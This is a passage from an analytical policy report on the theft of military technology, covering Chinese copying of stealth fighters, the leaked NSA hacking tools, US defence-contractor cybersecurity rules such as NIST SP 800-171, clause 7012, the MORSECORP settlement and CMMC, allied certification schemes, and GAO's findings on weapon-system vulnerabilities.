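The copier also lacks tacit knowledge, which engineers gain through trial and error and can't fully put into words. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

Gilli and Gilli's main case is the J-20, China's answer to the American F-22 stealth fighter. They write that Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including stealth fighter designs. China also had the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft, Russian technology and former employees of Western aerospace firms. It still needed about twenty years to bring the J-20 into service, in 2017, whereas Germany had matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships in three to five years before the First World War. Gilli and Gilli judged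 the J-20 still inferior to the F-22.

China had the most trouble with engines. It spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and an engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test. At an air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian engines. China's copy of the Su-27, an older Russian fighter, at one point reportedly needed an engine overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original. Iran's copies of the RQ-170 similarly reproduce its shape but not its engine.

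Gilli and Gilli also describe cases in which Americans had trouble reproducing their own technology. When the US Navy tried to remake Fogbank, a secret material in nuclear warheads, it had few records from the 1980s and almost none of the original staff. It succeeded after ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, the US Air Force asked for an estimate of the cost of restarting it, which came to $10 billion. That sum presumably included new tools and suppliers, so it doesn't measure lost knowledge alone.

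Some of the evidence is less favourable to Gilli and Gilli's argument than they suggest. They put the J-20's cost advantage over the F-22 at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they quote ($100–120 million against $143 million) give 16 to 30 percent. Their evidence on engines ends in early 2019, and China has since fitted J-20s with better engines of its own. *China's J-20 Fighter Is Now a 'Clear Threat' to the F-22 Raptor*, an opinion piece in The National Interest, says the aircraft has just about caught up in significant ways. Even if it is right, the long delay still supports their argument, though nobody outside China can say how much longer the work would have taken without stolen files.

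Later events weaken one of their examples, because they show that a copier can buy the capability it lacks. The Soviet Union learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers from an American spy ring led by John Walker, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets suitable machines and controls, in breach of Western export restrictions. Soviet submarines did become quieter, although experts disagreed about how much the machines had contributed.

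### Evidence from industry

Civilian cases support both sides of the argument. After China's state aircraft maker chose a Western engine for its C919 airliner, hackers spent years stealing data from aerospace firms. The security company CrowdStrike thought this had probably saved "several years and potentially billions of dollars", according to Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner*. But NDIA's *How China Conducts Cyber Industrial Espionage* (2019) noted that the C919 still relied heavily on foreign suppliers. The theft seems to have helped China design the airliner, but not build it without foreign parts.

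*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) compiles 164 publicly known cases of spying on American firms. China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years. Firms that survived attempted thefts without losing secrets had no such decline, which suggests that the thefts caused the losses. But Chinese exports in the affected industries showed no net gain over ten years, so China apparently failed to exploit much of what was stolen. Exports are a poor measure of military benefit, however, because an army can benefit from a stolen design that its country never sells.

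East Germany did better. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied reports from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989. They estimated that without this spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, and the gains were largest in industries closer to the West German technological frontier. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity quite well, but it also means that theft can greatly benefit a country that is only slightly behind.

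### A jet engine and a vision model

Someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to make the engine. Gilli and Gilli note that a variation of a tenth of a millimetre around a rotating part can matter, and that only a handful of producers have the expertise. A stolen vision model needs no manufacturing, and the copy produces the same outputs as the original when run on a commercial chip of the right type.

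Training also puts some tacit knowledge into a form that a thief can take. The developers may have spent months learning which images to include, how to label them and when to stop training. They might struggle to explain all these choices, but the weights contain the result. The thief does not gain the skill to make such choices again when the enemy changes its camouflage.

Some work remains even before then. The model needs images of a certain size and format, and the control program is written for the weight and motors of one airframe. A competent programmer with the source code could probably adapt both in weeks (this is a guess), whereas building an engine industry takes decades.

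The two products also differ in how much failure their users can accept. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli wrote that a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable for a single-engine fighter. If that were the risk on each flight, an air force with 100 such fighters, each flying 200 times a year, would have 20 engine failures a year. An attack drone destroys itself anyway, and its owner can send several:

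chance that at least one drone hits = 1 − (1 − chance that each one hits)^(number of drones)

If a poor copy of a drone hits its target half the time, four copies have a 94% chance of at least one hit, assuming their misses are independent. But drones with the same model share its blind spots, so a disguise that fools one may well fool all four.

Gilli and Gilli expected autonomy to make imitation harder because it makes both software and hardware more complex. They had already applied their argument to Chinese stealth drones in War on the Rocks. They are probably right about a large uncrewed combat jet, since the copier would still need the airframe, the engine and millions of lines of code that work together. Their argument is much weaker for the imagined company's quadcopter, because its motors, battery, camera and chip are all commercially available, and the software that makes it valuable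 is the easiest part to copy.

### Leaked attack software

There is little public evidence about the use of stolen drone models. The closest real-world test involves another kind of military software, the programs that intelligence agencies write to break into computers. Starting in August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers traced to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The public has never learned how the group obtained them.

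In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Windows to take over other computers on a network. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Four weeks after the release, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself, locking more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupting British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue and other tools and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. Western governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. Criminals also used EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

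None of these users needed the NSA's skill in finding the flaw. WannaCry was so poorly made that a researcher stopped most of its spread by registering an internet address that its code checked before running. This supports Altmann and Sauer's view that a crude copy is enough for some users. A group can also acquire such a tool without a leak. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that Chinese hackers had used versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, months before the first publication, and suggested that the hackers might have rebuilt them from the traces of an American attack.

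In a more recent case, an insider sold hacking tools privately. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris that makes such tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, having taken at least eight components over about three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, and prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. Williams had legitimate access to the company's secure network, so stronger defences against outside hackers would not have stopped him.

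Tools from the same company may have spread further. In March 2026 Google described Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones. A suspected Russian espionage group had used it against Ukrainians, and later so had a criminal group operating from China. TechCrunch reported, citing former employees, that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Whether it leaked through Williams's sales hasn't been publicly established.

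These cases show that other groups can reuse advanced attack software within weeks, but a stolen drone design would probably spread more slowly. EternalBlue ran on ordinary computers, its targets were already connected to the internet, and WannaCry copied itself for free. A drone's software needs an airframe, explosives and someone to bring it within range, and each extra weapon costs money.

The Shadow Brokers also released their tools to everyone at once, whereas a state that steals drone files usually has reason to keep them to itself while it hopes to use or defeat the weapon. North Korea and Russia already had experienced hacking units, so the two most destructive cases are weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

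In one respect, though, a leaked drone model might do more lasting harm than a leaked hacking tool. Microsoft could fix the software flaw behind such a tool for every customer with a single update. An army whose trucks a drone can recognise would have to disguise them or jam the drone vehicle by vehicle, and test whether the disguise works.

### Whether anyone needs to steal

If autonomous weapons are as easy to build as Altmann and Sauer suggest, stealing a design may hardly matter. They write that countless university laboratories and companies do the relevant research. By the time they wrote, the price of lidar, the laser sensor that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. A rival can start from open-source vision code, as Ukrainian developers do, without breaking into anyone's network, and security rules for defence contractors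 can't withdraw code that is already public.

This objection is strong if the aim is simply to have an autonomous weapon, but a good one also depends on private training images and test records, which commercial parts do not supply. Public image collections contain few pictures of camouflaged vehicles seen through smoke by a cheap, shaking camera. A developer without access to a war cannot easily produce such pictures, whereas Ukraine could draw on classified data from the front. Stolen test records save a rival from repeating failed experiments.

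Open technology is also no substitute for theft when the aim is to defeat a particular weapon, because a downloaded model may share only some of the weapon's weaknesses. But what a thief learns from stolen files can go out of date when the weapon is next retrained. To keep up, the thief would need lasting access to the developer's network, as the intruders at QinetiQ had.

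## 2015–2025: From self-assessment to certification of defence contractors

Since 2015, American defence contracts have included security requirements that should make lasting access to a developer's network harder to gain and easier to notice. For most of the next ten years, contractors assessed their own compliance. A theft of submarine secrets in 2018 and a critical audit in 2019 persuaded the Pentagon that it could not rely on these self-assessments, and in November 2025 it began to phase in a certification programme with outside auditors.

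### The 110 requirements

NIST first published SP 800-171, a list of security requirements for contractors' systems that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), in June 2015. Defence contracts use Revision 2, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020), which has 110 requirements in fourteen families. Most are a single sentence, such as "Limit unsuccessful logon attempts", and the contractor decides how to meet them.

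The table's last column gives the points a contractor would lose by ignoring a whole family, on a scale the Pentagon added later.

| Family | Requirements | What they cover | Points at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 22 | Who may open which files, and from where | 54 |
| Awareness and training | 3 | Whether staff know the risks and their duties | 11 |
| Audit and accountability | 9 | Logs of who did what | 19 |
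| Configuration management | 9 | Approved settings and software | 33 |
| Identification and authentication | 11 | Passwords and other proof of identity | 27 |
| Incident response | 3 | Handling and reporting break-ins | 11 |
| Maintenance | 6 | Repairs, and the people who do them | 18 |
| Media protection | 9 | Memory sticks, disks, paper and backups | 23 |
| Personnel security | 2 | Screening staff and closing leavers' accounts | 8 |
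| Physical protection | 6 | Doors, visitors and equipment | 14 |
| Risk assessment | 3 | Finding and fixing weaknesses | 9 |
| Security assessment | 4 | A written security plan and checks that it works | 13 |
| System and communications protection | 16 | Network boundaries and encryption | 42 |
| System and information integrity | 7 | Software fixes, malware and monitoring | 31 |

Under the access rules, a technician who assembles airframes at the imagined forty-person drone company should have no account that can open the model weights. Anyone logging in over the network needs a second proof of identity as well as a password, which QinetiQ did not require in 2010. The company must also control the use of memory sticks, since one could hold the whole model. It must keep logs that trace each action to one person, so that after a leak it can find out who copied the weights. It must also block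 all network traffic it has not specifically allowed and monitor what goes in and out.

A company could meet all these requirements and still miss the theft of such a small file. They make theft harder mainly by removing the easy ways in.

The requirements do less against tampering. NIST's *The Requirements*, which reproduces a chapter of the standard, is about protecting the confidentiality of CUI. A few requirements also help with integrity, such as those on malware and on approving system changes. But no requirement calls for checking training images for altered labels or mentions model weights.

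The list is also getting old. In May 2024 NIST replaced Revision 2 with Revision 3 (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024). Contracts normally refer to whichever version is current, so the Pentagon issued an exception to keep contractors on Revision 2 (summarised in ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation*). That spared firms from switching versions just as certification was about to begin. But the text of the requirements contractors must meet has hardly changed since 2016, before most drone makers were training their own models.

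### Clause 7012

Clause 252.204-7012, which contractors usually call clause 7012, makes NIST's list of security requirements part of defence contracts. It grew out of the 2013 rule on technical information. The Pentagon widened it in 2015 and 2016 to cover other kinds of controlled unclassified information (CUI), and gave contractors until 31 December 2017 to meet all the requirements.

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), keeps the 2013 rule's 72-hour reporting deadline. If an engineer at the drone company finds an unknown program on the server that stores the model weights, the company has 72 hours to report it. It must also look for evidence that protected information has leaked, and identify the computers, data and user accounts that the intruder reached. If it isolates the malicious program, it must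 send a copy to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center. It must keep images of the affected machines for at least 90 days after the report.

To file the report, the company needs a digital certificate from an approved supplier. A small firm that applies for one only after a break-in could use up much of the 72-hour reporting period on paperwork.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so it would not have helped QinetiQ find its intruders any sooner. The clause also defines a cyber incident as something done "through the use of computer networks", so, read literally, it does not require a developer to report a test drone that comes down intact on the wrong side of a border.

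If a developer stores CUI with an outside cloud provider, that provider must meet security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, the middle tier of the US government's scheme for cloud services. Subcontractors that receive protected information, such as the drone company's circuit-board maker, still take on the same duties. The final rule in the Federal Register (2016) exempted contracts solely for off-the-shelf products. A company that sells the military an unmodified commercial quadcopter may therefore have no duty under the clause to protect its design.

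Clause 7012 did not require anyone to inspect a contractor before it won work. By submitting an offer, a firm represented that it would implement the list. If it fell short, it had to write a plan for how and when it would close each gap, but it could keep the plan in its own files.

### The undersea-warfare theft of 2018

In January and February 2018, within weeks of the deadline for meeting the list's requirements, hackers broke into a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, a Navy research organisation in Rhode Island. They took 614 gigabytes, about thirty times as much as in QinetiQ's best-documented loss. Nakashima and Sonne report in *China hacked a Navy contractor* that the files included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that American submarines were to carry by 2020. The hackers also took sensor data, information about submarines' cryptographic systems and a Navy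 unit's library on electronic warfare.

No one has said publicly that any of this material was an autonomous weapon design. But much of it could help an enemy defeat a weapon without copying it, as a drone's test records could. James Stavridis, a retired admiral, told the reporters that the sensor data could show China the distance at which the United States would detect its submarines.

The contractor had kept all of the stolen data on an unclassified network. In an early version of The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, officials said that the files "would" count as classified once combined, which a later version changed to "could". The F-35 thefts had exposed the same problem. The Pentagon had otherwise kept the project so secret that it released little more than its name, Sea Dragon.

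Anonymous officials told the Post that investigators blamed a branch of China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency, in Guangdong province. The article does not describe the technical evidence, name the contractor or report whether the firm had met NIST's requirements. The theft is therefore poor evidence that the requirements were too weak, though it is better evidence that the Navy could not tell how well a contractor was protecting its data.

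The Navy's secretary ordered a review that October. Bayer, O’Connor and colleagues (2019), in *Cybersecurity Readiness Review*, drew on 85 interviews and 31 site visits and concluded that the Navy was preparing for a future battle while losing a cyber war already under way. According to Crowell's *Navy Identifies Defense Industrial Base Cyber Shortcomings in New Report* (2019), they described "a flood of breaches" at contractors despite clause 7012. CyberScoop quotes their conclusion that self-reporting had "demonstrably failed". The review did not investigate individual incidents, so these findings are the judgments of well-placed people rather than measurements.

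### The inspector general's audit of 2019

The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published better measurements in its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019). Defence Secretary Jim Mattis had asked for this review of contractors' security when the Navy theft became public.

The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had Pentagon contracts worth $1 million or more. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the contract involved no CUI, or the CUI was kept on government systems. The remaining nine held a total of 3,374 contracts. The auditors added a tenth firm from an earlier audit to see whether it had fixed its problems.

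All nine had weaknesses. Among the ten firms:

- eight did not lock users out properly after long inactivity or repeated failed logins;
- seven did not enforce strong passwords;
- six were slow to fix known weaknesses in their networks;
- six did not protect CUI on memory sticks and other removable media;
- three did not produce or review reports of activity on their systems.

The audit's summary lists seven firms that failed to enforce multifactor authentication, but the detailed text lists nine: two that did not use it and seven that had not put it on every workstation. A system administrator at one firm told the auditors that it was a financial hardship for small businesses. An official at another thought the locks on the building made it unnecessary. A third firm switched it on during the audit, so cost cannot always have been the obstacle.

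Nine firms are too few to estimate what share of all contractors fell short, and the auditors did not choose them at random. Still, if half of all contractors had been free of such weaknesses, the chance of finding them in all nine firms of a random sample would have been only 1 in 512, so the weaknesses were probably common.

The audit found more fault with the Pentagon than with the contractors. Contracting offices had no process for checking a bidder's security before awarding a contract. They did not always mark CUI, tell contractors which kind they were handling, or track which contractors held it. In one case, classified information remained in a commercial cloud and on a webmail server for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible agency acted promptly.

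According to the audit's background section, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, or about 74 a year. When the Pentagon wrote the 2013 rule, it predicted almost 33,000 reports a year. That prediction may have been far too high, but there is also good reason to think that many firms did not notice their break-ins or kept quiet about them.

The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon check contractors' compliance at least once a year. It also wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters, but the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer replied that government-wide CUI rules forbade such extra requirements. The inspector general disagreed. In 2025 a public tracking page for the DoD Office of Inspector General still listed two of the audit's recommendations as open.

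### A score between −203 and 110

From 30 November 2020, contractors had to give the Pentagon a score for their own security. The method is in the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020). A firm begins with 110 points, one for each requirement, and loses points for each one it has not met:

score = 110 − 5 × (gaps that could expose the network or let CUI out) − 3 × (gaps with a specific, confined effect) − 1 × (other gaps)

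A firm can lose five points on each of 44 requirements, three on each of 14 and one on each of 51. A firm that met none of them would lose 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points and score −203. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because a firm without one cannot be assessed and gets no score.

Suppose the drone company finds six gaps:

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Nobody controls the use of memory sticks on the training computers | 5 |
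| Nobody scans the network for known weaknesses | 5 |
| Only administrators and remote users need a second proof of identity | 3 |
| Engineers' accounts have more privileges than their work requires | 3 |
| The company has not decided where CUI may travel on its network | 1 |
| One person can both make and approve sensitive changes | 1 |

The firm loses 18 points and scores 92, which looks respectable, but an employee could still walk out with the model weights on a memory stick. Adding up points hides this kind of problem, because a thief needs only one way in or out and no single gap lowers the score by more than five points. The score is more useful for tracking whether a firm is improving than for predicting theft.

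The scoring method gives no points for a plan to close a gap and, in most cases, none for a partial fix. But companies calculate their own scores from their own descriptions of their systems, and the Department of Defense officially assigned such scores a confidence level of "Low". Government assessors could conduct a "Medium" assessment by reading the company's security plan, or a "High" one by also checking the evidence, preferably on site. Most scores remained "Low" because the Pentagon had tens of thousands of contractors and only a small team of assessors.

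### The False Claims Act and MORSECORP

A contractor that invented its score took a legal risk. The False Claims Act punishes companies that knowingly bill the government for something they have not delivered. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and private citizens can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money. In October 2021 the Justice Department announced that it would use the law against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity. A contractor makes a false claim when it bills the government knowing that it has not met its contract's security terms, so the department does not have to show that hackers stole anything.

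MORSECORP, a software developer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had contracts with the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it told the Pentagon that its score was 104, six points below the maximum. In May 2022 it hired a consultant to look for gaps. That July the consultant put the score at −142 and found that about 22% of the required controls were fully in place.

The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) sets out what happened to the score afterwards.

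| Date | Score | Who worked it out |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 104 | MORSECORP |
| July 2022 | −142 | Its consultant |
| June 2023 | 57 | An outside firm |
| October 2023 | 82 | An outside firm |
| May 2024 | 110 | An outside firm |

The company did not report the −142 score to the Pentagon and left the 104 in place for almost eleven months after the consultant's warning. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, the company's head of security, Kevin Berich, alleged in a January 2023 court complaint that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply and that the company had won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars through false statements. The government served a subpoena in March 2023, and the company corrected its score three months later.

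MORSECORP also admitted that from 2018 to September 2022 it had used an outside e-mail host without making sure the host met the cloud standard in clause 7012. Until 21 January 2021, the day it submitted its score of 104, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. Under the Pentagon's method, a firm without a plan can't have a score.

In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million plus interest, half of it as restitution. Berich received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company also paid nearly $200,000 towards Berich's legal costs. Under the agreement, the government could still bring criminal charges, pursue individuals or bar the company from future contracts. Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the agreement as the first such settlement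 based on a contractor's failure to reassess and promptly update its score.

Neither the agreement nor the government's announcement alleges that anyone stole data from MORSECORP. The case shows that a self-assessed score could be far wrong and that the Pentagon was poorly placed to notice. The consultant reported to the company, and no government assessor appears to have questioned the 104 in the two years before Berich sued. Berich was the head of security, and few other employees would have known how far the company fell short. MORSECORP took 22 months to raise its score from −142 to the full 110, even with investigators watching for much of that time.

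Insiders have prompted most of the other cases too. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 after a former cybersecurity manager sued. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes the settlements of 2025 as "a consistent drumbeat". Raytheon and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business paid $8.4 million that May, part of which went to a former director of engineering. In September, Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 over claims that a laboratory doing cyber research for the Pentagon had not run antivirus software and that the university had submitted a false score of 98.

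In a smaller case, Swiss Automation, an Illinois firm that machines metal parts, agreed in December 2025 to pay about $421,000 over claims that it had failed to protect technical drawings for parts it supplied to prime contractors. Its position in the supply chain is the closest to the imagined company's.

These sums might frighten a small firm into taking its score more seriously, but they are modest for a large one. With only a handful of cases a year among tens of thousands of contractors, a dishonest company is unlikely to face one. A careless company that wrongly believes it has earned a high score may not know that it is taking a risk.

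### CMMC and its redesign

The Pentagon had already decided to use outside auditors. In January 2020 it published the first version of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which had five levels. Every contractor in the programme would have needed an audit by an accredited firm, even if it held no CUI. Firms with CUI would have had to meet 20 practices on top of NIST's 110 requirements.

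Contractors objected to the expense, and small firms in particular warned that they might leave the defence market. In November 2021, after an internal review, the Pentagon announced a simpler version. It cut the five levels to three, dropped the 20 extra practices and let firms with less sensitive information assess themselves again.

| Level | For firms that hold | Requirements | Who checks | Firms expected |
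|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only basic contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year | 139,201 |
| 2, self-assessment | Less sensitive CUI | 110 | The firm itself, every three years | 4,000 |
| 2, certification | Most CUI | 110 | An accredited outside firm, every three years | 76,598 |
| 3 | CUI on the most critical programmes | 110 + 24 | Pentagon assessors, every three years | 1,487 |

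The last column gives the Pentagon's estimates. At every level, a senior official of the firm must also affirm each year that the firm still complies, which makes it harder for executives to claim ignorance in a False Claims Act case.

Level 2 uses the same 110 requirements and nearly the same arithmetic as the self-assessed score, but the main change is the proof required. The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* requires the assessor to mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and forbids accepting drafts or unofficial policies as evidence. The drone company could therefore no longer claim credit for a memory-stick policy that nobody had approved.

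The company could not pass with its score of 92 either. The rules allow a conditional certificate to a firm that scores at least 88, which is 80% of the maximum, if it closes the remaining gaps within 180 days. But each of those gaps must be worth only one point, except for encryption that lacks government validation. The company would have to deal with memory sticks, network scans, proof of identity and excess privileges before it could get even a conditional certificate. This rule corrects the worst fault of the score, which is that a firm can make up for a serious gap elsewhere.

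Level 3 adds requirements that NIST wrote to counter well-resourced, persistent attackers, which in practice are mostly states. In the known thefts from weapon makers, most of the thieves worked for states. Yet the Pentagon expected fewer than 1% of firms to need Level 3. A small drone developer would probably have to meet only Level 2, unless the Pentagon considered its programme critical.

### The final rules and the first certificates

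CMMC needed two sets of rules. The first, which set up the programme, came out in October 2024 and took effect that December. The second, which put CMMC into contracts, came out in September 2025 and took effect on 10 November 2025. Phase 1 began that day, almost six years after the Pentagon published the first version of CMMC.

Despite the long preparation, Phase 1 required only self-assessments at Level 1 or 2 in most new contracts that involved the programme, though the Pentagon could demand an outside certificate. A firm without a current status on record could no longer win such a contract. Outside certification was to become the norm for CUI in Phase 2, a year later, but the Pentagon halted that phase in 2026, as Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* reported.

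Some firms volunteered for certification early, usually because they expected a prime contractor to ask for it. By the start of Phase 1, only a few hundred had a Level 2 certificate, less than 1% of the 76,598 that the Pentagon expected to need one. There were fewer than a hundred accredited assessment firms. If all 76,598 contractors renewed every three years, a hundred assessment firms would each have to complete about 255 assessments a year, roughly one every working day. The Pentagon planned to build up to that many assessments over several years.

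The Pentagon estimated that a small firm would spend about $105,000 on a Level 2 certification over three years, and a larger firm about $118,000. A Level 2 self-assessment would cost a small firm about $37,000, and the yearly Level 1 check about $6,000. The Pentagon estimated the total cost to industry at roughly $4 billion a year.

For the drone company, $105,000 over three years is $35,000 a year. The Pentagon's 2013 rule of thumb set security budgets at 0.5% of revenue, so a company with annual revenue of $7 million would spend its entire security budget on certification and have nothing left for locks, licences or security specialists.

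The main weakness of the estimates is that they cover the cost of proving compliance with the 110 requirements but not the cost of complying. They leave this out because contractors had already been required to comply since the end of 2017. That reasoning is legally sound, but the inspector general had found weaknesses at every firm it examined, and MORSECORP had needed almost two years of work to meet all 110. For a firm in that position, complying may well cost more than the audit.

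For Level 3, the Pentagon did include the cost of implementing the extra requirements in its estimate, because they were new. It estimated that a small firm would spend about $2.7 million upfront, plus $490,000 a year. Few companies of forty people could afford that without help from a customer or an investor.

### Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan

America's allies have faced the same choice between trusting contractors and checking them. They have divided the work differently.

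| Country | Who must comply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| United States (CMMC Level 2) | Contractors and subcontractors that hold CUI | An outside firm for most, the contractor itself for the rest |
| Britain | Suppliers on contracts that the defence ministry rates as a cyber risk | Mostly the supplier, by questionnaire, with some outside certification |
| Canada | Suppliers on defence contracts that specify a certification level | The supplier at Level 1, an accredited outside firm at Level 2, the government at Level 3 |
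| Australia | Firms that handle classified material or weapons, or whose contract requires membership of the security programme | The defence department, partly from the firms' own annual reports |
| Japan | Contractors and subcontractors that hold the defence ministry's protected information | The defence ministry |

Britain's Ministry of Defence assigns each contract a risk level, and the supplier answers a questionnaire about the controls for that level. Suppliers usually also need Cyber Essentials, a national certificate for basic measures such as software updates and access control. The standard certificate also relies on the company's own answers, which an outside body reviews. In 2025 the ministry introduced a separate Defence Cyber Certification with outside assessors, but at first did not generally require it for contracts.

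Canada's scheme, launched in March 2025, is most like CMMC, with three levels and a similar division between self-assessment, outside firms and government assessors. The resemblance is deliberate, because Canada wanted its companies to remain eligible for American work. But Canada based its list of security requirements on Revision 3 of the NIST standard, which the Pentagon had told its own contractors not to use yet. A Canadian drone maker that sells to both governments may therefore have to track two versions of basically the same list.

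Australia's Department of Defence decides which firms to admit to its Defence Industry Security Program. Members report on their own security every year, and the department audits some of them. In 2021 the national audit office found that the department did not know which of its contracts required membership, or which ones should. The Pentagon's inspector general had made a similar finding about controlled unclassified information (CUI) in 2019.

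In 2016 an intruder spent months in the network of an Australian aerospace subcontractor with about fifty employees, only one of whom looked after its computers. The intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data, including unclassified information on the F-35. Officials said in 2017 that some of the firm's internet-facing services still had default passwords such as "admin" and "guest". The written rules of every scheme in the table would forbid such passwords, but an assessor who tried to log in would have found them in minutes.

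Japan modelled its standard on NIST SP 800-171 and began applying it to new contracts in April 2023. Three years earlier, Mitsubishi Electric, one of the country's largest defence contractors, had disclosed a major intrusion. The defence ministry checks contractors' security arrangements itself, which avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. This is easier for Japan than it would be for the United States because a few large companies do much of Japan's defence work.

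None of these schemes replaces CMMC for a company in the American supply chain. The US rules make no general exception for foreign subcontractors, so a British drone developer that handles CUI for an American prime contractor has to meet both governments' requirements.

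## 2018–2026: Security tests and rules in the purchase of weapons and drones

A CMMC audit checks whether a contractor protects certain files on its own network. It does not cover the weapon the contractor delivers, which may still have a default password or accept false software updates. The Pentagon checks weapons separately, through design rules, tests by its own hackers and, for small drones, a list of approved models. Most of these checks guard against tampering and hijacking, and only a few make designs harder to steal.

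### GAO's review of weapon tests

In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, its first report on the cybersecurity of weapons under development. The report drew on reports of tests that military teams ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and on interviews with staff from nine large programmes. Nearly all the major weapons that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that an enemy could have used to stop a mission. GAO left out the weapons' names to keep the report unclassified.

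In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system within an hour and full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online. One team took over the operators' terminals and watched how they responded, and another displayed instructions for users to insert two quarters to continue.

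A Pentagon test official told GAO that these times are a poor measure of security, because an enemy who can spend months on an attack will not care whether a password takes hours or days to break. The methods are more informative. Most of the teams used simple tools, and some of the flaws were elementary. One weapon gave ordinary users fewer rights than administrators but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

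Operators rarely noticed the intruders. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without detection. Another rebooted the system it was attacking, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In a third test the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

The tests mainly show how easily an enemy could tamper with a weapon or hijack it. They also show that data can be stolen, since several teams copied data and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. But they cover only theft from the weapon itself. GAO did not look closely at security on contractors' premises, and in at least one test the team could not test part of a system because it ran on the contractor's corporate network.

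### How the programmes responded

Some programme offices already knew about the flaws. One had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had found a solution but had not put it in place, and blamed contractor error. In another programme, testers exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had found.

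Weapons programmes can have good reasons to delay software fixes, because a faulty fix to a missile, unlike one to an e-mail system, could be catastrophic. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months.

Many officials believed their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons nobody had tested. They usually pointed to the security controls they had applied. Others said the tests were unrealistic because the testers were given more information about the design than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency disagreed, saying that an enemy has more time and money than a test team and that the extra information makes up for some of the difference.

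Hackers have stolen data from defence contractors. A hacker who has stolen a weapon's source code and test records may know as much about the design as the testers did.

GAO also gave several reasons why the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total:

- Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system.
- Teams with so little time look for the easiest way in, and do not list all the others.
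- The tests mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill.
- They did not cover counterfeit parts, and they generally left out industrial control systems, which run such things as a ship's engines.
- Some weapons had never had a test at all.

Testers can therefore prove that a weapon is vulnerable by breaking into it, but failing to break in is only weak evidence that it is secure. GAO's evidence is also limited because the agency did not publish how many weapons "nearly all" refers to, and because engineers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons reached the troops.

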